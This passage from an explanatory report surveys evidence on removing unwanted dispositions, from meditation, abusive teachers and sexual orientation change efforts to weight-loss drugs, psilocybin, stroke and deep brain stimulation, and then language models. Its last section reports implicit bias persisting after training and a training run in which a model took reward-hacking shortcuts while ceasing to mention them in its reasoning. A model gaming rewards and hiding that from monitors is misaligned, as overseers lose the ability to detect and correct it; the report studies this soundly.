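Meditation can also cause harm. Ehmann and colleagues list emotional distress, cognitive difficulties and physical discomfort, as well as mania or psychosis in intensive retreats, where serious practitioners expect to make the most progress. Ordinary courses seem much safer. In the buprenorphine trial, the only harm the researchers linked to the programme was one case of mild pain during a movement exercise. But Goldberg and colleagues found that trials report adverse effects inconsistently, so nobody has a reliable overall rate.

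### Teachers who abused their students

Some of the strongest evidence against permanent removal comes from the conduct of senior teachers. Sogyal Rinpoche was one of the best-known Tibetan teachers in the West. His organisation asked the law firm Lewis Silkin to investigate him, and in 2018 the firm concluded that he had subjected some students to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Joshu Sasaki had trained in Zen since boyhood and taught in California for about fifty years. In 2013 a council of Buddhist teachers published testimony that he had groped and sexually harassed female students for decades. Chögyam Trungpa, who founded a large network of Tibetan Buddhist centres, drank heavily for years and died in 1987, in his late forties.

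These men had practised far longer than almost anyone in the trials, and their traditions had recognised them as masters. Yet their behaviour involved the dispositions that the training is supposed to end. At the least, decades of practice and a senior title don't guarantee that those dispositions are removed. The cases can't provide a failure rate, because scandals are much more likely to become public than the blameless lives of other teachers. The men's positions also gave them opportunities that most people never have, with devoted students who were reluctant to object.

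The traditional reply is that such teachers had not completed the path. This is partly fair, because the fetters model allows a stream-enterer to have real insight and still feel lust and anger. Tibetan and Zen schools also certify teachers by their own standards, not the Pali Canon's four stages, so Sasaki's rank did not certify him as a non-returner.

If good behaviour is the only sign that someone has completed the path, the reply is untestable, because any teacher who misbehaves can be said not to have finished. The usual explanation for failed attempts to erase fear memories has the same weakness. If someone can practise and teach for fifty years without reaching the third stage, as the reply implies, the success rate among ordinary meditators must be very low.

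Testing the claim requires a way to identify non-returners other than by their lack of anger and desire. Theravada commentaries describe a state in which all experience stops for hours or days, and hold that only non-returners and arahants can enter it, so the ability to enter it could serve as a sign. The three men in the brain-scan study reported being able to reach this state, called "extended cessation." If their reports are accurate and the commentaries are right, these men should have no ill will or sensual desire left, although modern teachers may apply the term to something easier to achieve. The researchers measured the men's brain activity. Observing how such people respond to insults, frustration and temptation over several years would test the claim much more directly, and a few clear outbursts would show that either the sign or the claim is wrong.

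## Attempts to change sexual orientation

Many gay and bisexual people, most of them religious, have tried to get rid of their attraction to their own sex. Few groups have rejected a disposition so firmly or worked against it for so long, so their experience is a good test of whether people can remove a disposition they reject. The attraction hardly ever went away, and many of them eventually stopped rejecting it.

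Same-sex attraction is not a disorder. *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), a review by an American Psychological Association task force, describes it as a normal and positive variant of human sexuality. American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their diagnostic manual in 1973, and the World Health Organization removed it from its own in 1992. According to the review, most people who try to change their orientation hold strongly conservative religious views. They therefore reject their attractions largely because of social and religious pressure, although many have sincerely made that rejection their own.

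### Years of prayer and effort

In the twentieth century, doctors tried to "cure" homosexuality with methods as extreme as electric shocks and castration. More recently, people have mostly tried to change on their own or through their church. *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts, Identity Conflict, and Psychosocial Health Amongst Same-Sex Attracted Mormons* (Dehlin, 2015) reports a 2011 survey of 1,612 current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which teaches that same-sex relationships are sinful. Among those surveyed, 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change their orientation. The table shows the most common methods among the men who tried.

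| Method | Share who used it | Average duration (years) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer, fasting and other religious practice | 77% | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| Individual effort, such as suppressing thoughts | 58% | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Counselling by church leaders | 50% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Psychotherapy | 37% | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Support groups | 15% | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Men who turned to religious practice started at an average age of about 17. On the rating scale, 1 meant severely harmful, 3 meant not effective and 5 meant highly effective. People who rated a method as effective often meant that it had eased their depression, improved their family relationships or helped them accept their attraction. They generally did not mean that their orientation had changed.

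### How many reported a change

Only 32 people, or 3.1% of those who had tried, described any change when they wrote about their efforts, and none said the attraction had ended. Fifteen wrote that the attraction had become weaker or less frequent, and twelve mentioned only a change in behaviour. One person was suppressing the attraction, and wrote of still thinking about a same-sex relationship every day but not acting on it.

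Dehlin also used the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (attracted only to the other sex) to 6 (attracted only to one's own). Of 1,019 people who had tried to change their orientation, one both identified as heterosexual and gave a rating of 0. Men who had tried averaged 5.1, compared with 4.9 for men who hadn't, so there was no visible sign that years of effort had changed their orientation.

The survey probably missed some people who believed they had changed, because it recruited Mormons with same-sex attraction, and someone who had lost the attraction might not have volunteered. One conservative support group also refused to advertise it. But these gaps would have to be very large to turn 3% into a common outcome. *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Among Current or Former LDS Church Members* (Dehlin, Galliher and colleagues, 2014), the published article on the survey, describes sexual orientation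 as "highly resistant to explicit attempts at change".

The task force similarly found, from research published between 1960 and 2007, that lasting change was uncommon, but most of the studies were poor. Only six were rigorous experiments, all of them early, and only one of those compared treated people with an untreated group. In some early studies, as many as 74% of participants dropped out. Some men became less aroused by sexual images in the laboratory, but there was little evidence that this carried over into daily life. Courts had ordered many of the early participants into treatment, so their results are weak evidence about people who rejected the attraction themselves.

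A newer study, *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026), followed people forward in time and had a comparison group. The researchers disagree about change efforts, and they include a member of the 2009 task force and a co-author of the most favourable long-term study. They surveyed about 300 current and former Mormons in 2022 and again in 2024. Those who were trying to change in 2022, or had stopped within the previous year, rated their same-sex attraction 0.04 points higher two years later on a seven-point scale, while everyone else rated theirs 0.03 points lower.

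Only 39 people in the first group gave usable ratings, but those ratings make an average fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The study could have missed people who had changed before it began. Most participants already identified as gay, lesbian or bisexual, and 43% of those surveyed in 2022 did not return.

### Studies that reported success

According to Psychiatric News, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer was instrumental in removing homosexuality from the diagnostic manual, so his 2003 study caused a stir when it suggested that therapy could help some gay people become heterosexual. He interviewed 200 people who reported such a change. Because he selected them for reporting success, the study could not show how often people succeed, and its conclusion depended entirely on their accounts being true. According to *Researcher apologizes for study of gay therapy* (2012), Spitzer admitted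 at the time that he had no proof, but thought aspects of the accounts made them hard to dismiss.

Spitzer changed his mind in 2012. In a letter to the journal, he wrote that there had been no way to tell whether the accounts were valid or "self-deception or outright lying". He apologised to the gay community, and to anyone who had wasted time and energy on therapy because they believed he had proved that it worked.

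The later paper *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation Change* (Sullins, 2026) repeats part of this design but improves on it by comparing people who had therapy with people who did not. All 183 participants had reported a change in orientation, so the study cannot show how many of those who try to change succeed.

Jones and Yarhouse (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Attempted Religiously Mediated Sexual Orientation Change*, avoided this problem by following people while they tried to change. They recruited 98 people from Christian groups affiliated with Exodus International, an organisation that promoted "freedom from homosexuality". After six to seven years they could classify 61 of them, nearly all of whom chose their own category.

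| Outcome | People | Share of those classified | Share of all who began |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conversion": much less same-sex attraction, much more attraction to the other sex | 14 | 23% | 14% |
| "Chastity": no sexual activity, and attraction slight or not distressing | 18 | 30% | 18% |
| Still trying, with modest change at most | 10 | 16% | 10% |
| No significant change, but had not given up | 4 | 7% | 4% |
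| Had given up, without adopting a gay identity | 3 | 5% | 3% |
| Had given up and adopted a gay identity | 12 | 20% | 12% |
| Not classified | 37 | – | 38% |

Jones and Yarhouse count the "conversion" and "chastity" groups as successes by Exodus's standards, which gives a success rate of 53%. However, people in the "chastity" group could still be attracted to their own sex, so at least some of them had suppressed the attraction. "Conversion" is closer to removal, but it required only a substantial reduction in same-sex attraction.

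The people who had joined a group less than a year before the study are the best guide to what a newcomer could expect. Their average Kinsey rating for attraction hardly changed, from 3.5 at the start to 3.7 at the end. Among people who had already been trying for one to three years, it fell from 4.6 to 2.9. The second group probably did better because people who weren't making progress had already left. Five of the 57 newcomers reached "conversion", which is 9% if everyone who dropped out is counted as a failure. That assumption is too harsh, since several people left the study saying they were healed. In *Change happens*, a press release published by MercatorNet, Jones and Yarhouse warned that their headline percentages were probably too optimistic for newcomers.

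Even the 9% may not be due to the programme. Eleven of the 61 people with attraction ratings at the start and end of the study started on the heterosexual side of the scale, and the study had no comparison group. Attraction can also shift without any attempt to change it. Jones and Yarhouse cite Lisa Diamond's ten-year study of 89 young women, in which 12 came to call themselves heterosexual, though only three of the 12 reported no remaining attraction to women. Jones and Yarhouse also accept that some "conversions" may have been changes in how people described themselves. Exodus sponsored the research, according to The Christian Century's *New 'ex-gay' study lauded by right but faulted on methods* (2007).

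The study is reasonable evidence that a few people's reported attractions shift considerably while they are trying to change, but weak evidence that trying caused the shift.

### Did the efforts cause harm?

Many people say that trying to change hurt them. One of Dehlin's participants, blessed by a bishop who promised that change was possible, wrote, "Every day I didn't change, I thought I was more a failure". Surveys in several countries link change efforts with depression, self-injury and suicidal thoughts. The task force found that early treatments using shocks or other unpleasant stimuli had left some patients depressed, suicidal or without sexual feeling.

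Those who doubt that the attempt itself is harmful point out that most of this evidence comes from people's recollections. Someone who has left a church may blame past unhappiness on its teaching, and someone still trying to change may overrate the benefits. People who are already depressed may also be more likely to try. Jones and Yarhouse found that average psychological distress fell slightly during their study, and they suggest that harsh or inept methods could explain the harm some people suffer. The editorial *Reassessing Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2025) argues that professional guidelines have often gone beyond the evidence.

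The slight fall in distress is not very reassuring, because people often join such groups when they are most troubled and would tend to feel better later anyway. The study had no comparison group to check this, and those who felt worst may have dropped out.

Lefevor and colleagues provide better but still inconclusive evidence. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who were trying to change, or had recently stopped, averaged 9.7 in 2022, compared with 6.9 for the others. Two years later, when most of them had stopped trying, the averages were 7.8 and 5.9. The groups did not differ in suicidality. The lasting gap in depression could be a delayed effect of trying to change, but nobody had measured these people's depression before they first tried. They were also much more likely to wish they were exclusively heterosexual, and that wish could have caused both the attempt and the depression.

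Attempts to change sexual orientation therefore clearly harmed some people, especially through aversive treatments, but it is uncertain how much of the average difference in depression they caused. This uncertainty does little to strengthen the case for trying, because the intended result is so unlikely.

### When the judgement gives way

In Lefevor and colleagues' sample, about 75% had tried to change their sexual orientation at some point. In 2022, only 14% were trying or had recently stopped, and in 2024 only 5%. Since the attractions of those who tried had not measurably changed, most of them presumably stopped for reasons other than success.

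Dehlin's survey gives a clearer idea of how the conflict ended. Of its participants, 53% had rejected their religious identity, 6% had rejected their sexual identity, 37% kept the two separate and 4% had combined them. Rejecting a religious identity is not quite the same as accepting an attraction, and both surveys relied on volunteers. Still, far more people in these groups seem to have come to accept their attraction than to have removed it. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that trying to change is a typical stage for gay people raised in a conservative religion, and that many begin to question their negative beliefs about same-sex attraction only when the effort fails.

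This is strong evidence that firm, lasting rejection isn't enough to remove a disposition. Many of these people badly wanted to change, believed that their salvation depended on it and worked at it for a decade or more. Sexual orientation may be unusually hard to change, so we can't assume that attempts to change tempers or habits fail as often.

It also shows that reflection can end a conflict by changing the judgement instead of the disposition. This isn't always an improvement. People may stop condemning something because they have failed to give it up, as some of the ethics professors may have adjusted their views on voting to fit how often they voted. A man who accepts his violent temper also ends his inner conflict, but his family is no safer. Coming to endorse same-sex attraction was reasonable because there was nothing wrong with it, which would have been just as true if the efforts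 to remove it had worked.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

Philosophers often use Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to discuss mistaken rejection. Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, helps Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner, a woman who never did Huck any harm. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't give Jim up and says "white". Afterwards he condemns himself as weak.

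Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), describes Huck's situation as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's arguments support his conscience, and he acts well because his feelings override them. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged that mass murder was hard on those who carried it out and praised his men for overcoming their feelings. Bennett doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win, since a mother may have to hand a screaming child to a doctor. He recommends checking principles against sympathies, so that we become suspicious of a principle that repeatedly requires cruelty.

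Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. She argues that during their weeks on the river, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and that this stops him, although he could not state it as a reason. So in her view, his reluctance is more than soft-heartedness that happens to lead him to do the right thing. If she is right, the disposition Huck rejects responds to a fact that his considered judgement leaves out.

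The two philosophers disagree about how much praise Huck deserves, but both think his sympathy is better than the principle he uses to condemn it. If Huck could have removed that sympathy when he got into the canoe, he would have, and Jim would have gone back to slavery.

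## Drugs and brain changes that act on the urge itself

People who reject an urge to eat, drink or smoke can sometimes weaken it directly with a drug or brain surgery. This is the closest humans come to direct self-modification, which means changing the mechanism that produces a disposition instead of practising different behaviour. That mechanism is brain tissue in a person and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in an AI model. The person has to choose the treatment and tolerate its side effects, but doesn't have to train the urge away.

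### Appetite during and after weight-loss drugs

After a meal, cells in the small intestine release a hormone called GLP-1, which helps control blood sugar and makes people feel full. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, acts on the same receptors as GLP-1 but stays in the body much longer, so one injection a week is enough. It makes the stomach empty more slowly and affects brain regions involved in appetite and reward. People who take it tend to feel less hungry and get full sooner, whether or not they have resolved to eat less.

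About half of those who start a GLP-1 drug stop within a year. *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (2026), a review in the BMJ, combined 37 studies of 9,341 adults who had taken various weight-loss drugs, old and new, for an average of 39 weeks. After stopping, they regained about 0.4 kg a month overall, and 0.8 kg a month with newer drugs such as semaglutide. At the overall rate, they would return to their starting weight in 1.5 to 2 years, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that stopping weight-loss drugs is linked to faster regain*. This is a projection, because researchers followed people for only 32 weeks on average after they stopped.

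People regained weight about 0.3 kg a month more slowly after diet and exercise programmes than after drug treatment, regardless of how much weight they had lost. Their regain after the programmes was roughly 0.1 kg a month. If these rates held steady, someone who had lost 8 kg would regain it all in 20 months after drug treatment and in nearly seven years after a programme.

Dimitrios Koutoukidis, one of the reviewers, suggests that people on the drugs never have to practise eating differently, so they have no strategies to use when they stop. This is plausible, but the review also found that people who had behavioural support alongside a drug lost more weight yet regained it just as fast, which counts against his explanation. Perhaps it is hard to practise resisting hunger while a drug is suppressing it. A simpler explanation is that people can keep doing what a programme taught them after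 it ends, whereas stopping a drug ends the whole treatment.

The regain is good evidence that the drugs don't permanently remove the tendency to overeat, but it doesn't show whether people's hunger returned to exactly its old level, because weight is only an indirect sign of appetite. A lighter body burns less energy, so someone whose appetite stayed a little smaller could still regain some weight. Losing weight can also make people hungrier than before.

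### Semaglutide and drinking

Semaglutide may also reduce the desire for alcohol, possibly because eating and drinking share some of the brain's reward pathways. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. For 26 weeks, half had weekly injections of semaglutide and half had salt water instead. Everyone could also have up to ten sessions of CBT.

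At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy-drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide, leaving about 5 a month, and by 26.4 points with the placebo, leaving about 9. Craving, measured on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo.

These are good results for a drug of this kind. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports that doctors would have to treat about four people with semaglutide for one extra person to benefit substantially, compared with seven or more for approved alcohol drugs. But the trial was small, and its data are compatible with any number from about 2 to 30. Some participants hardly responded even at the highest dose.

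Blood tests support the difference between the groups. A marker of recent drinking fell in people who took semaglutide but did not change on average in the placebo group, even though people in that group reported drinking nearly half as much alcohol as before. Some of them may have exaggerated their progress. Others may already have cut down before the first blood test, because the researchers used each person's heaviest 30 days out of the previous 40 as the starting point.

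Many participants could probably guess what they were taking, since 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group felt nauseous. Five people left the placebo group after getting semaglutide elsewhere. Nausea is unlikely to explain the reduction in drinking, which continued after the nausea had mostly passed.

A smaller trial measured something closer to the disposition itself, the craving people feel when researchers show them alcohol. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that 50 people took semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. The tablets did not clearly reduce this craving, the trial's main outcome, but they did reduce heavy-drinking days and the craving people reported in daily life. The trial was small and measured craving in the laboratory with a single question, so it could have missed a real effect. Or people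 may have thought about alcohol less in daily life but still wanted it when it was in front of them.

Semaglutide seems to affect how much people drink on a given day more than whether they drink at all. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), a trial with 48 people who were not seeking treatment, a low dose reduced weekly craving and the number of drinks on drinking days, but not the number of drinking days. In the Copenhagen trial, the semaglutide group had somewhat more alcohol-free days than the placebo group, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. This pattern would make sense if the drug makes people feel sooner that they have had enough, as it does with food.

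Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after the injections stopped. If drinking follows the same pattern as weight, heavy drinking will gradually return, but nobody has yet tested this properly.

### One dose of psilocybin

People take psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, only once or a few times, and it leaves the body within about a day. *Psilocybin or Nicotine Patch for Smoking Cessation* (Johnson, Naudé and colleagues, March 2026) compared a single high dose with a standard 8 to 10 weeks of nicotine patches in 82 smokers, who had typically tried to quit six times before. All were offered the same 13-week course of CBT.

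In sessions before the dose, therapists encouraged participants to see the psilocybin experience as a chance to reflect on what smoking meant in their lives. On their chosen quit day, participants took psilocybin and lay on a couch for most of the day with eyeshades and music. They discussed the experience with the therapists the next day and in later sessions.

| Six months after the quit date | Psilocybin (42 people) | Nicotine patch (40 people) |
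|---|---|---|
| No smoking since the first two weeks | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| No smoking in the past seven days | 52.4% | 25.0% |

Breath and urine tests backed up what people reported, and anyone who dropped out counted as still smoking. The psilocybin result is far better than that of ordinary attempts to quit, but the first row is based on 17 people in one group and 4 in the other, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

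Everyone knew which treatment they were getting. People who hoped to try psilocybin may have been more determined to quit after taking it, and about 65% of the participants had already used psychedelics, far more than in the general population. The psilocybin group spent a median of 30 hours in treatment visits and the patch group 17, mostly because of the long dosing day. The patch group could have psilocybin after the six-month check, which may have given some of them less reason to persevere. However, they did about as well as people using patches usually do, so disappointment at not getting psilocybin probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

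An earlier pilot study by some of the same researchers had even better results. Of its 15 participants, 80% were not smoking at six months and 60% at 30 months. They had up to three doses and more therapy, which may explain the difference, but results also often shrink when researchers repeat a small study with a comparison group.

Psilocybin does not act directly on the receptors that nicotine uses. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it may instead change how people see themselves, or make their thinking more flexible. A man who has always thought of himself as a smoker trying to stop might come to think of himself as someone who doesn't smoke. If so, psilocybin may partly work by strengthening the person's judgement that they shouldn't smoke, or by making that judgement matter more to them.

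The trial can't show whether the urge went away, because its published results give craving scores only from the start. The people who stopped smoking could have lost the desire for cigarettes or become better at refusing them. But an effect that lasts six months after one dose can't depend on the drug still being in the body.

### Smokers whose urge disappeared after a stroke

The best evidence that people can lose an urge completely comes from accidental brain damage. A 38-year-old man whom researchers call Nathan smoked 40 cigarettes a day until he had a stroke. Scientific American's *Stroke Damage May Help Smokers Kick the Habit* reports that he told doctors the next day that his "body forgot the urge to smoke". The stroke had damaged his left insula, a region deep in the brain that helps produce conscious feelings about the state of the body.

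Nathan's case led Nasir Naqvi and colleagues to compare 19 smokers with damage to the insula and 50 with damage elsewhere in the brain. Their 2007 study counted people as having lost the addiction only if they met four conditions:

- They quit within a day of the injury.
- They never started again.
- They found quitting easy.
- They had felt no urge to smoke since.

Twelve of the 19 people with insula damage (63%) met all four criteria, compared with four of the other 50 (8%). The two groups differed less in how many had quit for any reason (13 of 19 compared with 19 of 50), and that difference could be due to chance. People often stop smoking after a stroke because the stroke frightens them, but those with insula damage who quit usually did so without a struggle. They also reported no loss of appetite or pleasure in food, so the damage had not weakened every desire.

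These patients come closer to removal, as defined here, than almost anyone else on record. They quit without effort, felt no craving and did not relapse. The main weakness of this evidence is that the patients described from memory how they had quit. Later studies partly fix this by following patients forward from their stroke. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* describes one such study of 156 smokers. Those with insula damage were more likely to stay off cigarettes for three months and had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms. Another review, *The Insula*, reports that some people with insula damage do relapse, but that they tend to abstain for longer first.

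Damage elsewhere can have the same effect. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* (Jing, Jing and colleagues, 2021) found a strong link between losing the addiction and damage to the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, although only 11 of the patients had damage there. *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit* (Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues, 2022) studied 129 daily smokers with brain damage. Of these, 34 (26%) quit immediately, without difficulty, craving or relapse, while 69 (53%) went on smoking. The damage that ended the addiction was scattered across the brain, and no single location predicted who would quit.

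Joutsa and colleagues therefore used brain scans of 1,000 other people to find what each damaged spot is normally connected to, meaning the regions where activity usually rises or falls when activity at that spot rises. The spots whose damage had ended an addiction shared a pattern of connections. Their activity usually rises with activity in the insula and certain other regions, and falls when activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex rises. Among 186 other patients, damage to spots with a similar pattern of connections went with a lower risk of alcoholism.

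If this is right, the urge to smoke depends on a circuit that damage can interrupt at many points. Among patients who took psychological tests, those who had lost the addiction did not clearly differ in intelligence, memory or mood from those who still smoked. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove one urge without affecting the rest of the mind, but the tests could have missed subtler changes.

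Nathan lost the urge to smoke without having rejected it. The New York Sun's *Scientists Isolate Part of Brain Tied to Smoking Urge* reports that he enjoyed smoking and had no intention of giving it up. In nearly every other case in the record, people reject the disposition first and then struggle to remove it. When something directly changes the mechanism behind an urge, rejecting the urge may matter only because it leads someone to choose the treatment.

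### Electrodes in the reward system

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain. Wires under the skin connect them to a battery-powered device below the collarbone, which sends out continuous pulses of current. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off. To treat addiction, they usually target the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in reward.

*Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the human studies, most of which describe only a few patients. The table shows some of the larger studies, and its figure for smoking comes from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of neuromodulation therapies for substance use disorders*.

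| Substance | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (randomised trial) | 12 | Alcohol-free days rose from 28% to 74% over 18 months |
| Alcohol (longest follow-up) | 5 | Two abstinent for years, three drank less |
| Heroin | 8 | Five abstinent for over three years, two relapsed, one lost to follow-up |
| Several drugs | 4 | Two abstinent, for over 520 and over 1,150 days |
| Tobacco | 10 | Three quit |

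The smokers had received stimulation for other conditions such as OCD, but the rest of these patients had severe addictions that other treatments had failed to help, so even modest success rates among them are notable. But most of the studies had no comparison group, and the patients received far more attention from doctors than people with addictions usually do.

The randomised trial is the best test so far. In *Deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens in treatment-resistant alcohol use disorder*, all 12 people had the operation, but for the first six months the device was on in only one group, and patients didn't know which group they were in. The main outcome was continuous abstinence, which didn't clearly differ between the groups, but people with the device on had more alcohol-free days and less craving. Everyone had stimulation after six months, so the 18-month figure has no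 comparison group.

All five people in the alcohol study with the longest follow-up reported that their craving had gone completely, yet three of them still drank. They may have overstated the change. If they didn't, people can keep drinking out of habit, for company or for other reasons after the craving has gone, and removing an urge is only part of removing the behaviour. The usual problem for people who have quit is roughly the reverse, in that they no longer drink but still feel the craving.

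Stimulation can also cause unwanted changes. Several patients developed hypomania, a state of unusually high energy and poor judgement, which doctors could often end by adjusting the current. One patient's device became infected. One heroin user improved at first, then relapsed several times and died of an overdose, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders*. In *A single case report of STN-DBS for severe crack-cocaine dependence*, doctors placed the electrodes in a different brain region, and the patient's craving rose and fell whether the device was on or off.

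It is also unclear whether stimulation takes the desire away or satisfies it. Some heroin users felt intense euphoria, similar to heroin's, when surgeons briefly stimulated their nucleus accumbens and a nearby region during operations. If long-term stimulation has a weaker version of this effect, it would resemble a nicotine patch, which supplies some of what the person craves. In one experiment, stimulation made alcohol-dependent rats drink more.

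### When the treatment stops

Turning off a stimulator is a more direct test than most of whether it has changed the urge or is only suppressing it. Accidental tests in two patients with OCD gave opposite results. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man who had recovered well enough to exercise, volunteer at his church and get married. He went away for a four-day weekend without his charger, and the battery ran out. Over about 24 hours his symptoms returned in full, including severe depression and suicidal feelings.

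After a few months of stimulation, the other patient no longer felt any urge to wash, and his score on a standard OCD scale had fallen from 22 to 3. At a routine check, his psychiatrist found the battery flat. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that he was still well, although nobody could work out how long he had gone without stimulation.

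The addiction cases differ in the same way. One methamphetamine user relapsed when doctors reduced the current because of side effects, although one of his electrodes had also missed its target. One heroin user stayed off the drug for three and a half years after his stimulation ended. Another stayed abstinent through nine months in which the device was secretly off, and later had it removed. Stimulation may have had a lasting effect on these two people, or given them enough time without heroin for their lives to change. They might also have stopped without it, since most people who become dependent on a drug eventually do.

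The first OCD patient and people on weight-loss drugs are clear cases of suppression, even though it takes them little effort. Their relief lasts about as long as the treatment. That can still be a good outcome for someone who can continue indefinitely, much as people take blood pressure pills for life. But the relief depends on a supply of drugs or a charged battery, and on the person still wanting the treatment.

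Even a permanent change to the brain doesn't always remove an urge permanently. Surgeons in China have destroyed part of the nucleus accumbens in people addicted to opioids or alcohol. Levin-Carrion and colleagues report that 54% of one group of 78 heroin users were abstinent four years later. The share was about 75% with two of the surgical methods and about 30% with the other two, so small differences in which tissue the surgeons destroyed seem to matter a great deal. About a quarter of those tested had psychological side effects, most of them temporary. In another group, appetite, weight and sexual desire changed after surgery.

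Nearly half of the 78 patients had not stayed abstinent, although the destroyed tissue could not grow back. In some, the surgeons may have missed the tissue that produced the urge. In others, the rest of the brain may have sustained the urge, or relearned it once they went home to the places and people they associated with heroin.

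## Removing trained tendencies from language models

Developers change the mechanism behind a language model's tendencies every time they train it, whereas doctors rarely change the tissue behind an urge. The mechanism is the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to the text it receives. The first stage of training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a vast amount of existing text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, shifting the weights slightly so that similar answers become more likely. Developers can also score the model's answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

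In nearly all of this work, a developer or researcher judged that a tendency was bad and tried to remove it, and the model took no part in the decision. The experiments therefore show how well people can remove a tendency from a model. Far fewer experiments address whether a model would remove a tendency that it rejected itself.

### Bias that ordinary tests miss

Developers train chatbots not to express prejudice, and on obvious questions the training works. In one standard bias test, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by replying that it didn't have enough information. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word-association task based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), but scored the models on which words they put together instead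 of on speed. A model might get a list of words about home and work and have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. Its score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

If Julia gets five home words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time.

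The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. When GPT-4 had to put "white" or "black" after 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant ones and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. This may partly reflect the ordinary use of "black" for mourning and gloom, since the bias weakened, but did not disappear, when the task used names of African origin instead.

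The word task also forces a choice that a model might never make in real use, so Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate as the executive. Decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes too, though less strongly than the associations. The models refused to answer only about a fifth of the time.

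Training had evidently taught these models to avoid openly prejudiced statements but left most of the associations in place, much as many people who reject prejudice still show a bias on the IAT. The associations probably come from the text that models learn from. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies of much simpler programs that learn only from how words occur together in ordinary writing and acquire associations resembling people's IAT results. Training on a few thousand polite answers may do little to change associations learned from billions of sentences.

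A model can also point out its own bias without losing it. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced stereotyped associations, then immediately identified the bias when asked whether it could be wrong. But a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the model would have the same associations in its next conversation. The 2026 paper found that letting models reason before they answer reduces implicit bias in some cases. That is closer to overriding the associations than to removing them, and it fails whenever the model answers without reasoning.

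Bai and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are no guide to the size of the bias in current models.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

During training, models sometimes get high scores without doing the task properly, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Developers can often catch these shortcuts by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

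*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, so someone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

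Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. Its output would have omitted about 11 at the start and about 46 at the end, so the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, and signs of a shortcut are only indirect evidence of one. But in a comparable Google run where training did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably did cause it to stop mentioning them in the first run. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

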